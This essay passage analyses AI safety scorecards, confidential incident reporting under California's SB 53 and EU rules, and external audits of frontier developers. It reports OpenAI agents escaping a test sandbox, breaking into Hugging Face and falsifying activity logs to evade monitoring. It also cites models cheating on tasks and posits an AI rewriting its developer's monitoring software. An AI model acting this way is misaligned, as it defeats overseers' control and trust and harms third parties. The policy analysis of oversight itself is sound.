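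Companies could abuse the rule by giving the same excuse every time, such as "commercially sensitive". A common format makes that harder because readers can see which other companies filled in the same field. If four developers publish the number of attempts behind their scores and a fifth calls it a trade secret, customers and journalists can ask why only that company needs to keep it secret. The excuse will be hardest to challenge when every company leaves a field blank, and a regulator would then have to decide whether to accept it.

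## Public scorecards and whether companies respond to them

Few customers or job applicants would read nine safety frameworks side by side, even if every developer reported in the same format. Scorecards spare them the work. A scorecard's producers choose a list of questions, assess the evidence they collect on each company, and combine their judgements into a score. Readers learn that one company got a C and another an F, but not necessarily which answers made the difference. Two scorecards have gone through several editions. The Future of Life Institute publishes the AI Safety Index twice a year, and researchers at Stanford and other universities publish the Foundation Model Transparency Index.

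### How the AI Safety Index reaches a grade

For the July 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute used 37 indicators in six domains. An indicator is a topic on which its staff collect facts, such as bug bounties or protection for whistleblowers. They gathered evidence up to June 3, mostly from public documents, and sent each company a 35-question survey. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, though xAI had answered earlier surveys.

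Seven experts then gave each company letter grades in the domains they knew best, deciding for themselves how much each indicator should count. The Future of Life Institute converted the letters to points, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. It averaged the experts' grades within each domain and then averaged the six domain scores. The table also shows the institute's overall scores from a year earlier.

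| Company | Score, July 2025 | Score, July 2026 | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
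| Z.ai | 0.62 | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | – | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The numerical scores are a better guide than the overall letter grades, which the institute appears to round down. Anthropic's 2.66 is closer to a B- (2.7) than to the C+ (2.3) it received. If the institute rounded to the nearest letter, Anthropic would get a B-, xAI and DeepSeek would each get a D-, and only Mistral would fail. The title of eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) is therefore true only if scores are rounded down. The institute also grades OpenAI's 2.28 inconsistently, as a C in its table and a C+ in its text.

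Five of the nine companies have published safety frameworks, and the institute concludes that these have "weak teeth". Few of their thresholds are numerical, so outsiders can't tell what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards. Independent audits are rare, and it's often unclear who can stop a release. OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group. Meta's framework gives its board no power over deployment decisions. xAI has no procedure connecting a crossed threshold to a decision about release.

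xAI got only a D for its safety framework, one step above Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which have published no framework but got some credit for having dedicated safety teams.

### Stanford's transparency index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers only what companies disclose. Its researchers ask 100 questions about a company's main model, from the sources of its training data to how many people use it, and give a point for each satisfactory disclosure.

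| Edition | Companies | Average score | Top score | Source of the evidence | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Researchers' own search | Original 100 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Companies' reports to the researchers | Same 100 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40.7 | 95 | Reports from 7 companies, researchers' search for 6 | 9 unchanged |

According to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Rishi Bommasani, one of the leaders of the first edition, hoped the comparison would motivate companies to become more transparent. It seems to have worked at first. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* used the same questions six months later, and the average score rose by 21 points. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, attribute much of the rise to new disclosures. Companies published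 new information on an average of 16.6 questions, and every company scored in both years published some. This is the best evidence from either scorecard that companies respond to being scored, though some of the new information was easy to disclose, such as a statement that they used no human labour to create training data.

The fall in the average score in 2025 doesn't prove that companies became more secretive, because the researchers replaced 55 questions and revised 36, making some stricter. Under the old rules, a developer could earn a point for describing its model's abilities as broadly as "text generation". The researchers also scored some companies for the first time, including xAI, which got 14.

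But some companies disclosed less. AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Companies also became less willing to take part. In 2024, 14 of the 19 companies the researchers contacted submitted a report, compared with 7 of 23 in 2025. One company that declined said it didn't see itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. More companies would probably have taken part if a poor score had harmed them more.

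Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI finished in the middle of the ranking. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from a high one. That is plausible, but the five might also cluster because they have similar secrets to protect. IBM, which scored 95, isn't competing to build the most capable model and has less to lose by describing how it trains its own.

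### What the scores leave out

The most serious criticism of the AI Safety Index is that its graders see little beyond what companies choose to disclose. The institute accepts this, saying that it has to assume official reports are truthful and often can't distinguish poor disclosure from poor practice. It responded by choosing indicators on which public evidence reveals real differences, filling some gaps with the survey, and calling for outside verification. This is a reasonable way to build a scorecard, but the institute still can't assess how well companies protect their model weights, so a company could guard them poorly without losing points.

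Graders mostly treated missing evidence as a bad sign, as the unraveling argument requires, but they sometimes disagreed. When grading governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some found little to evaluate, while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there.

Companies that answer the survey also give graders more to criticise. OpenAI was the only one to explain how its outside testing related to internal deployment, and it admitted that testers finished only after a period of broad internal use. The institute then advised only OpenAI to evaluate these risks before broad internal use, though the companies that gave no explanation may do the same or worse. OpenAI still had the best result for risk assessment, so its candour doesn't seem to have hurt its grade much.

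Critics can also object that scorecards treat disclosure as if it were safety. This objection is weak against the Stanford index, whose researchers claim to measure only transparency. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) likewise explains that a model can perform well while its developer discloses little. The objection is stronger against the AI Safety Index, which mixes disclosure with safety. Under information sharing, a company gets credit for answering the institute's own survey and for endorsing an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe, though neither makes today's models safer.

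In its defence, the institute says its risk assessment domain covers tests companies have carried out, not ones they have promised. For current harms, graders use results from other researchers' safety tests, and the institute agrees with one grader that these don't fully represent real-world harm.

Another option is to test the models directly. The security company Gray Swan does this in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, testing each new model and keeping the questions private so that developers can't train on them. One test measures how often a model cheats on ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Google DeepMind's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8%, so a single grade for the company would have hidden a large difference between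 its models. But tests of public models can't measure weight security or internal deployment.

The weighting of questions also attracts criticism. The institute says it wants experts to use their judgement and concedes that this makes grading less consistent. It also keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed. Because all six domains count equally, an indicator counts for more in a domain that has few of them. If graders weighted indicators evenly within each domain, each of the four on safety frameworks would make up 1/24 of the overall score, and each of the ten on information sharing only 1/60.

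Military use would count for 1/54 of the score. *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) contrasts Anthropic's first place with reports linking its technology to an attack on a school in Iran. Anthropic's chief executive said he didn't know how the military had used the system. A reader who cares most about military use could reasonably rank the companies differently.

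Some of the ranking would be the same under any weighting of the domains. Google DeepMind has a higher grade than Meta in every domain, so no set of weights could put Meta ahead. Lower down, the order is more sensitive to the weights. If the current harms domain were left out, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and xAI would all score between about 0.6 and 0.8, too close to rank from the published figures. The institute had just added two indicators to that domain, on safety incidents and military use, which may have contributed to xAI's fall from fourth place to seventh.

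Wan and colleagues give every question one point so that they don't have to judge how much each should count. But a developer then gets as much credit for disclosing how much water it used in training as for describing how it prevents theft of its model weights.

### Who acts on the results

Rivals clearly watch some scorecards. In October 2026, Google announced that Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which measures model capability, according to PYMNTS's *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices*. Anthropic then overtook Google, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* notes that both companies cite the index. The institute grades safety against an absolute standard, which is more honest than grading on a curve but gives the leader less to advertise, because the top company gets only a C+.

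Companies sometimes match each other's safety promises. In September 2026, OpenAI pledged to follow Anthropic in hosting embedded outside evaluators, but it was responding to an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, not to a grade. The clearest responses to the scorecards are the new disclosures of 2024 and the answers to the institute's survey. Both show that companies will supply information when someone asks for it and publishes who refused, but not that companies changed how they work.

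Some evidence suggests that companies selling mainly to businesses disclose more. The three highest scorers in the 2025 Stanford index, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses. On questions about how companies build their models, these three and Amazon earned about five times as many points on average as the other nine, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. This may be because business customers ask more questions. But all four companies had prepared their own reports for the researchers, and companies that did so scored considerably higher. The index's questions about building models also concerned training data and computing power more than safety. One company declined to take part because it thought this kind of transparency unsuitable for a business that sells to other businesses.

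Buyers may use the scores to decide what to ask a supplier, as Exame recommends. A contract that required a minimum grade, or a customer who switched suppliers after a bad grade, would be stronger evidence that the scores influence buyers.

Wan and colleagues name investors among those who might put pressure on companies, but none of their 100 questions and none of the institute's 37 indicators measures whether investors do. A funding round that depended on a company fixing a criticised practice would be good evidence that they do.

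The scorecards offer no evidence on whether insurers respond to them either. An insurer would care about a grade only if it predicted claims, and a few editions covering nine companies can't establish that. Court cases are more useful to insurers. The graders, who gave Meta a D-, mention a $375 million jury finding against it over children's safety, and an insurer can price that without knowing the grade.

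Staff have more influence, because a company can't easily replace its best researchers. The institute's graders cite Meta's enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement and dissent among Google DeepMind employees over military contracts. These cases show that staff object to some practices and that companies sometimes try to silence them, but not that a scorecard prompted anyone to object. The scorecards contain no evidence on whether grades influence job applicants. A company could find out by asking people who turned down its offers.

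### Competition or the law

The institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union. SB 53 gave them a reason to publish even if no rival or customer read the frameworks.

The timing helps a little to separate the two explanations. Twelve companies already had frameworks in May 2025, four months before California enacted SB 53, so that law can't explain why frameworks exist. Competition could be the reason, but companies had also promised at an international summit in Seoul in 2024 to write frameworks, and they already knew from SB 1047 that a law might come.

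A better test would use the date of every framework revision. If companies tended to revise their frameworks just before the institute stopped collecting evidence, or soon after a bad grade, the scorecard would be a likely cause. Revisions clustered before legal deadlines would suggest that companies were responding to the law. A single revision is weak evidence because, with two scorecard editions a year and several new laws, it could easily fall near both a scorecard date and a legal deadline.

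Companies outside the law's reach offer another comparison, but it can't yet separate the law's effect from that of competition. The five companies with frameworks are the five most likely to fall under SB 53's main duties, and the other four are Chinese or French. The law could explain this pattern, but so could competition, because the five are all American-owned and compete for many of the same customers and researchers. The institute adds that Chinese companies may make fewer voluntary commitments partly because their regulators communicate expectations differently.

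SB 53's revenue threshold could provide a fairer comparison, because frontier developers below it don't have to publish a framework. If several published detailed ones anyway, competition would be a more convincing explanation, though some might just be preparing to cross the threshold.

The most informative test compares items that the law requires with items that it doesn't. Suppose a scorecard recorded these changes over a year, in points out of 100:

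| | Items the law requires | Items no law requires |
|---|---|---|
| Companies the law covers | +20 | +5 |
| Companies it doesn't cover | +5 | +5 |

Covered companies gained 20 points on required items and 5 on the rest, while other companies gained 5 on both. The law is the best explanation for the extra 15 points. The 5 points that everyone gained could come from scorecards, competition or anything else that affected them all. If covered companies had gained 20 points on both kinds of item, the law would explain much less. This method can misjudge the law's effect, because a company that is already writing a required framework might publish optional items with it, and companies outside the law might copy those covered by it.

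Nobody seems to have published such a calculation for AI companies, but the 2026 index contains some of the data needed for one. SB 53 doesn't require companies to promise a pause in development, and the four top-ranked companies moved backwards on that item. The law also doesn't require trials of how much a model helps human volunteers cause harm, and no company ran one on the flagship model that the institute assessed. Axios took the index as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a lasting replacement. All this fits the view that the law, more than competition, produced the fuller frameworks.

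The law can't be the whole explanation, because the five companies with frameworks face much the same legal duties, yet their grades for those frameworks range from B- to D. The difference might come from competition or from how much each company cares. The scorecards may also have influenced the laws. Wan and colleagues say that the first Stanford index informed the EU AI Act's transparency rules. If so, a company that complies with those rules is responding indirectly to a scorecard.

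Pauses and human trials are also expensive, so companies might refuse to compete on them but still compete on something cheaper. It costs a developer very little to publish the standing instructions it gives its model and a document on how the model should behave, and SB 53 doesn't require either. Of the nine companies in the index, only Anthropic publishes both. If OpenAI and Google DeepMind started publishing both soon after losing marks for not doing so, the law would be an unlikely reason.

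## Reports that go to regulators and not to the public

Public scorecards reveal little about weight security or internal deployment. Developers must report some of the missing information, but only to governments. Rivals and customers can't react to a confidential report, so any pressure on developers has to come from the officials who read it.

### What California's emergency agency receives

In California those officials work at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Its web page on SB 53, titled *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, links to a portal for two kinds of report. One covers critical safety incidents, which members of the public can also report. The other summarises a developer's assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

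SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, if it results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

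The injury condition leaves a large gap in the reporting of weight thefts. If a thief copied the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer wouldn't have to tell OES unless someone was harmed as a result, and it might take years to trace an injury back to the theft. Late in the bill's passage, legislators narrowed some categories to incidents that cause actual harm, according to a California Legislature analysis. They kept a broader definition for the law's whistleblower protections, under which a theft of weights that leads only to property damage also counts.

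A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to OES. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to alert a suitable authority, which could be the police rather than OES. The report can be brief. OES's form must ask for the date, a short description, why the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use.

Large developers must send their internal-use summaries every three months or on another "reasonable" schedule that they choose and report to OES in writing. The law doesn't require OES to agree to that schedule, and it doesn't list what a summary must contain.

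OES must review developers' incident reports. It or the Attorney General may pass them to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. SB 53 has no similar provision for the internal-use summaries, which OES must restrict to staff with a specific need to know. The law also doesn't expressly let OES demand the full assessment, inspect the company or order a change. If a company reports in a summary that a model has been rewriting the company's monitoring software with little supervision, OES can ask for details, but SB 53 doesn't require the company to provide them.

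Both kinds of report are exempt from California's Public Records Act. From January 1, 2027, OES must send the Legislature and the Governor a yearly report with anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The yearly report doesn't have to mention the internal-use summaries, so the public might not learn how many OES receives.

OES could also stop receiving some incident reports. The law allows it to accept compliance with a federal reporting rule in place of California's, provided the federal rule is roughly as strict, even if the federal reports never go to California.

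### An attack below the reporting threshold

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. At a legislative hearing on August 10, a deputy director of California's Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says this is because the state's law covers only incidents that injure people or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

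Both reasons are open to question. A model that deceives its developer can trigger a report without harming anyone, and the exclusion applies only to tests designed to elicit deception, whereas OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking. METR found that the agents had falsified parts of their activity logs, which looks a lot like deceiving the developer to get around its monitoring. However, METR published this only after the hearing, and to require a report, the behaviour would also have to show a materially higher catastrophic risk. The developer is the first to judge whether it does, and if it decides that the behaviour doesn't, OES may never learn that the question arose.

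OES doesn't appear to have published how many reports of either kind it has received. At the August hearing Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. An absence of incident reports would therefore be weak evidence that no incidents had occurred.

California has also had trouble getting information by other means. On November 16, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the attack, alleging a public nuisance and unfair competition. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports his office's claim that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but hasn't answered detailed questions about those incidents. The complaint describes OpenAI's response to subpoenas as "a smattering" of public information,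 blog posts and redacted messages. No court has tested these allegations. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson calls the company's response to the attack "extensive and transparent" and says it will keep sharing information with Bonta's office.

California may soon require more reports. In September, Governor Newsom asked state agencies how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The November recommendations would expand incident reporting and shorten the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra told CalMatters that he would move quickly with legislators to put "full incident reporting" into law. OpenAI had also asked the state to amend SB 53 and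 expand its safeguards, according to Chen's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (2026).

The wider definition would probably matter more than the shorter deadline. OpenAI announced its role in the attack on July 21. If the attack had been reportable and OpenAI had discovered its role that day, it would have had to report to OES by July 23 under the proposed rule and by August 5 under the current one. The public would have known before either deadline. A 48-hour deadline is most useful when an incident is still under way and the company has said nothing publicly.

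A wider definition would also give OES many more reports to read. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list how to sort incident information as one of the design choices California faces as it implements SB 53. If one developer sends 80 reports and three are serious, the agency needs people who can tell which three. OES seems to be hiring some people who can do this, as one of the Carnegie writers has since joined the agency.

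### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and covers developers above the same computing and revenue thresholds as SB 53. They will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Large developers must also publish a safety framework and register with a new state office, which opened its portal on November 10. As in California, the theft of model weights counts as an incident if it leads to death or injury, and incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

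The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which also covers Illinois, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The published frameworks provide that transparency, but California and New York have so far required companies to disclose incidents only to officials.

The European Union's regulator receives more information and can do more with it. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice give their full safety frameworks to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. They also send it their model reports, normally by the time they release each model. The code calls for a report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, including a theft of model weights, even if nobody is injured. Signatories have to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where necessary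 to assess or reduce the risks.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for these models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a company to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model from the European market. A company that refuses a formal request for information, or answers it misleadingly, can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, 3% is €600 million. California can seek at most $1 million per violation for a missing report under SB 53. But EU officials must protect the trade secrets they receive, so customers and rivals see little more than they do in California.

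### What confidentiality buys

California's legislators justified the secrecy by saying that releasing these reports could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. This is convincing when a company has found a gap in its monitoring and hasn't closed it yet. Confidentiality should also make companies more candid, because an official's disapproval usually harms them less than bad publicity.

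Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer discovers it isn't monitoring a third of its internal agents. If it keeps quiet, there is a 10% chance that others find out, which would cost it $21 million in penalties and lost business.

| What the developer does | Expected cost if reports are public | Expected cost if reports are confidential |
|---|---|---|
| Reports the gap and leaves it open | $8 million | $1 million |
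| Keeps quiet and leaves it open | $2.1 million | $2.1 million |
| Closes the gap before a report is due | $5 million | $5 million |

The developer keeps quiet if reports are public but tells the regulator about the gap if they are confidential. It leaves the gap open in either case. To get the gap closed, the regulator would have to add more than $4 million to the cost of reporting it and leaving it open. A developer that expected this would keep quiet instead, because silence costs only $2.1 million. Companies may therefore be candid with a regulator only as long as it does little with what they report.

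A higher chance of catching concealment would solve this problem. At 25%, silence would cost the developer $5.25 million. Public reporting would then be enough to make the developer close the gap, while confidential reporting would work only if the regulator insisted that the gap be closed. Confidentiality is therefore most useful for problems that outsiders are unlikely to discover, provided the regulator has the power to inspect. The Commission has that power, but SB 53 doesn't give it to OES.

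Rivals also have a private channel. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have agreed to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities through the Frontier Model Forum, but it found few details of how they use this channel. A company that learns of a rival's weakness this way can check its own systems for it, but customers can't use the information to choose between companies.

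Private notices can still become public if the recipients are free to disclose them. In September, OpenAI said it had notified dozens of organisations about harmful or unexpected activity by its models. It generally withholds the names of organisations that need protection, but recipients can disclose the notices, according to MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity*. Newspapers reported that two federal departments and the Securities and Exchange Commission were among those affected. A duty to warn the victims of an incident might therefore make more information public than a duty to tell OES.

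### Publishing some of it

OES's yearly report will publish totals without names. Totals protect companies well in an industry with hundreds of them, but less well in one this small. Suppose only five developers could have filed, and OES reports four incidents. All five would be under suspicion, and a developer with no incidents would get no credit. It could announce that it filed nothing, and SB 53's ban on false statements about managing catastrophic risk would probably make it risky to lie about this. If four developers made that announcement, readers would know that all four incidents happened at the fifth. They still couldn't tell whether the other four were safer or had just monitored their models less carefully.

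In the first year, a misleadingly low total may be the bigger problem. If none of the 80 loss-of-control incidents in Bonta's account met SB 53's definition, OES could omit them all and its yearly report would still be accurate. The report would be more useful if it also explained which kinds of incidents companies don't have to report.

Readers would learn more if each report were released after a delay than if only a total were published, because they would see which company it came from. In the example, reporting confidentially costs the developer $1.1 million less than keeping quiet, so it would still report if later publication cost it less than that. A longer delay lowers this cost, but readers then learn about models that the company has already replaced. Twelve months seems a reasonable compromise. The release date should be fixed, so that the company wants to fix the problem before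 then. If the date depended on the repair, the company would have a reason to postpone it. OES could extend the delay for details that were still dangerous.

OES could publish whether each company has filed its internal-use summaries. Every large developer must file these summaries, so disclosing that one has filed wouldn't embarrass it, and publishing the date wouldn't help a thief. A public list might show that Developer A files every three months and has never been late, while Developer B chose to file once a year and is two months overdue. Journalists could ask B why without having read either company's summaries. The list would also partly answer Bauer-Kahan's question about compliance. Publishing who had filed incident reports would backfire, because it would expose companies that reported a problem and spare those that hid one.

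SB 53 exempts the summaries from public records requests, but it is less clear whether the exemption covers a list of filing dates. OES would also need to know which companies should be on the list. New York's registration requirement should reduce that problem in New York. Developers don't have to wait for either state, since nothing in SB 53 stops them from publishing their own filing dates, or the summaries with sensitive details removed. If one developer did this, its rivals' customers could ask those rivals for the same information.

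## How an external safety audit works

California's emergency agency reads the reports developers send it, but SB 53 doesn't expressly let it inspect the developers themselves. An external auditor examines the records behind such reports. How much rivals and customers learn depends on what the auditor examined, how much the company let the auditor see and what the auditor was free to publish, all of which the company can influence.

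### Testing a model and auditing a company

Most outside testers evaluate models, so they can find out how often a model helps with a cyberattack, but not whether staff were using it before anyone had reviewed it. An evaluator testing Anthropic's public models couldn't have noticed that the company's biological-weapons filters weren't running on its contractors' platforms.

Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for drawing a wrong conclusion about a company from correct findings about the part examined. An auditor can make this error by examining only the company's best-behaved model, or by testing settings that the company later changes. Components that are safe separately can also be dangerous together, and strong protections on a public service don't stop someone from stealing the model's weights from poorly guarded storage.

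The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes between assessors who check how a developer ran its own tests and assessors who apply different methods. Its report leaves out broader audits and legal compliance checks, the assessments most likely to cover hidden practices. An audit can include model evaluations, but the auditor also examines the company's decisions, computing hardware and security.

### From criteria to publication

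METR reviewed one section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, in which Anthropic judged that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. The review was narrower than a full audit, but METR documented the process unusually well.

The auditor and the company first agree on the criteria for judging the company. In a compliance review, the criteria come from the company's own framework. Brundage and colleagues would add regulations, standards and industry practice, but concede that nobody has yet written detailed, widely accepted criteria for frontier AI. METR asked whether Anthropic had explained its evidence clearly, whether the reasoning supported each claim, and whether METR itself agreed.

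**Scope.** The scope is the set of models, teams, dates and dangers the auditor will examine. A company can steer an audit towards its strongest area without lying. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to be free to widen the scope when they find something unexpected, and to list what they left out and why, including anything the company refused to show them. METR, for example, stated that it had not reviewed the sections on chemical and biological weapons.

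**Access.** Auditors can learn what a company meant to do from documents, what staff believe they do from interviews, and much of what happened from logs. The company controls access to all of these and has reason to be cautious. Homewood and colleagues mention an Amazon Web Services insider who spotted a weakness during a security compliance review and later used it to reach Capital One's banking data. A company can make auditors read sensitive files on site and can record every file they open, but those records also reveal what interests the auditors. Staff may hold back in interviews because they fear retaliation or stand to gain from a release.

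If a company refuses access without good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an adverse conclusion. A sceptical buyer does the same when a seller withholds information, but the auditor has a better idea of what is missing.

**Testing.** The auditor then checks samples of records or of the model's behaviour. A company that sees the test questions could train its model on them, so Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to do so. Auditors can also plant distinctive text among the questions to detect such training later.

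METR mainly had to test the strength of a survey Anthropic had relied on, which asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher. The lowest probability they could choose was "<50%", so someone who thought the chance was 1% had to give the same answer as someone who thought it was 49%. Anthropic followed up with five employees who at first gave other answers, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But METR learned from correspondence with Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question.

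**Conclusion.** METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence other than Anthropic's. METR's own tests suggested low risk, and months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had only Anthropic's evidence. Auditors wouldn't have a record of public use for a model that only the company's staff use. A company can influence the conclusion by supplying more evidence, but it may also have a less visible influence, because auditors may be lenient with a company whose money or cooperation they will need again.

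**Checking for errors and secrets.** METR began the review on March 6 and sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on March 25. It sent a draft on April 14 and shared two final versions on April 27. One version assessed the Risk Report as written, and the other assumed Anthropic would correct its account of the survey. Publishing both let readers see what the company had agreed to fix.

A nondisclosure agreement let Anthropic redact METR's text or veto publication, though METR hopes to remove the veto from future reviews. Anthropic used neither power. It had also let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so outsiders would probably have noticed a veto. Without that permission, a company could block an unfavorable review without outsiders knowing it had existed.

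**Publication.** METR (2026) published both versions on May 8, nine weeks after starting. By then, Anthropic had published the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that the review doesn't cover. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit conclusions lapse automatically when a company changes something the conclusions depend on. They would give the full audit report to the board and a standard summary to the public. The company could write its own summary, but the auditor would have to attest that it was fair.

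### What a sample can and can't reveal

Auditors rarely have time to read every record, so the size of the sample limits what they can conclude. Suppose a developer made 5,000 internal deployments last year, counting each new model version it gave to each team, and 100 of them (2%) skipped the review that its framework requires. Each time an auditor picks a deployment at random, there is a 98% chance that it had a proper review. The chance of finding at least one skipped review in n picks is approximately:

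1 − 0.98^n

This is 64% for 50 picks and 95% for 150. The last column of the table shows what an auditor can say after finding nothing wrong.

| Deployments checked | Chance of finding a skipped review | Highest skip rate still plausible after a clean result (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 64% | 5.8% |
| 150 | 95% | 2.0% |
| 300 | 99.8% | 1.0% |

Finding no violations in a sample of 50 is therefore weak evidence of compliance, since the developer could have skipped the review for nearly 300 deployments. Random sampling is also unlikely to find a single serious violation. If the developer skipped the review only once, for its most dangerous model, an auditor who checked 150 deployments would have a 3% chance of finding it. Auditors should check every deployment of the most capable models and sample the rest.

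These figures hold only if the auditor is equally likely to pick any deployment. If the company chooses the files, it can take all 150 from the 4,900 that are in order, and the auditor will find nothing wrong. The company may do this without intending to deceive, since a manager asked for typical examples will naturally send tidy ones.

Even a random sample can't catch failures that are missing from the records. If the company compiles its list of deployments from its review system, the 100 that skipped the review won't be on it. The auditor could check all 4,900 entries and report perfect compliance. If half of the 100 left an entry, a random sample of 150 would include at least one of them a little under 80% of the time, but the auditor would tend to estimate the failure rate at 1%, half the true rate.

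To avoid this, the auditor can start from the logs of which models answered staff requests and then check for the matching reviews. The company could still leave out a whole system. Brundage and colleagues suggest "compute accounting", which tracks how a company used its computing power and could reveal undisclosed models. They accept that this is technically difficult, so in less intensive audits the auditor will probably have to take the company's word.

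### The choices in a compliance review

Homewood and colleagues identify six questions that a company has to settle before a compliance review, and suggest three approaches to each.

| Question | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews? | A Big Four firm | A Big Four firm and a firm that evaluates AI models | A Big Four firm and specialists in several fields |
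| What evidence do they use? | High-level sources, such as organisation charts and board minutes | Also process documents and staff interviews | Also observation of daily work, system logs and technical tests |
| How do they judge compliance? | Against the framework as written | Against a short list of specific controls | Against a detailed list of controls |
| What does the company disclose? | That a review took place | The overall result to the public, and a summary to key customers, industry bodies and governments | A summary to the public, and detailed results to those key groups |
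| What happens if it falls short? | No delay to its plans | It delays certain actions until it complies in a few key areas | It delays certain actions until it complies in a broader set of key areas |
| When does the review happen? | Whenever the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

Controls are specific requirements that make vague promises testable. A company might promise in its framework to "solicit internal and external feedback" on a report about a model's abilities. A reviewer who judged this promise as written might pass the company even if it had only emailed one professor. The company could instead turn the promise into controls, such as a requirement that two outside specialists comment in writing at least ten days before a release. The reviewer would test a random selection of these controls. But the company, or a firm it hires, usually designs the controls,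 so the company can still choose weak ones.

Reviewers can also grade each process's maturity on a five-step scale from "reactive" to "optimized". Homewood and colleagues think this probably goes beyond what a compliance review needs.

An AI specialist adds little to a review based on organisation charts, and a reviewer who sees only those charts can't test detailed controls. Timing also affects what the reviewer sees, because staff may behave better when they know the annual review is near. A review before each major release makes staff most careful when mistakes matter most, but problems that arise between releases can go unnoticed. If the company promises to delay a release until it complies, it has a strong reason to fix problems, though perhaps also to fix them hastily.

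Homewood and colleagues believe that leading developers could manage either of the first two approaches in their first review. The minimalist version would do very little for competition, because the reviewer could confirm that a company had a committee to review internal deployments, but not that the committee had reviewed any models.

### Four levels of assurance

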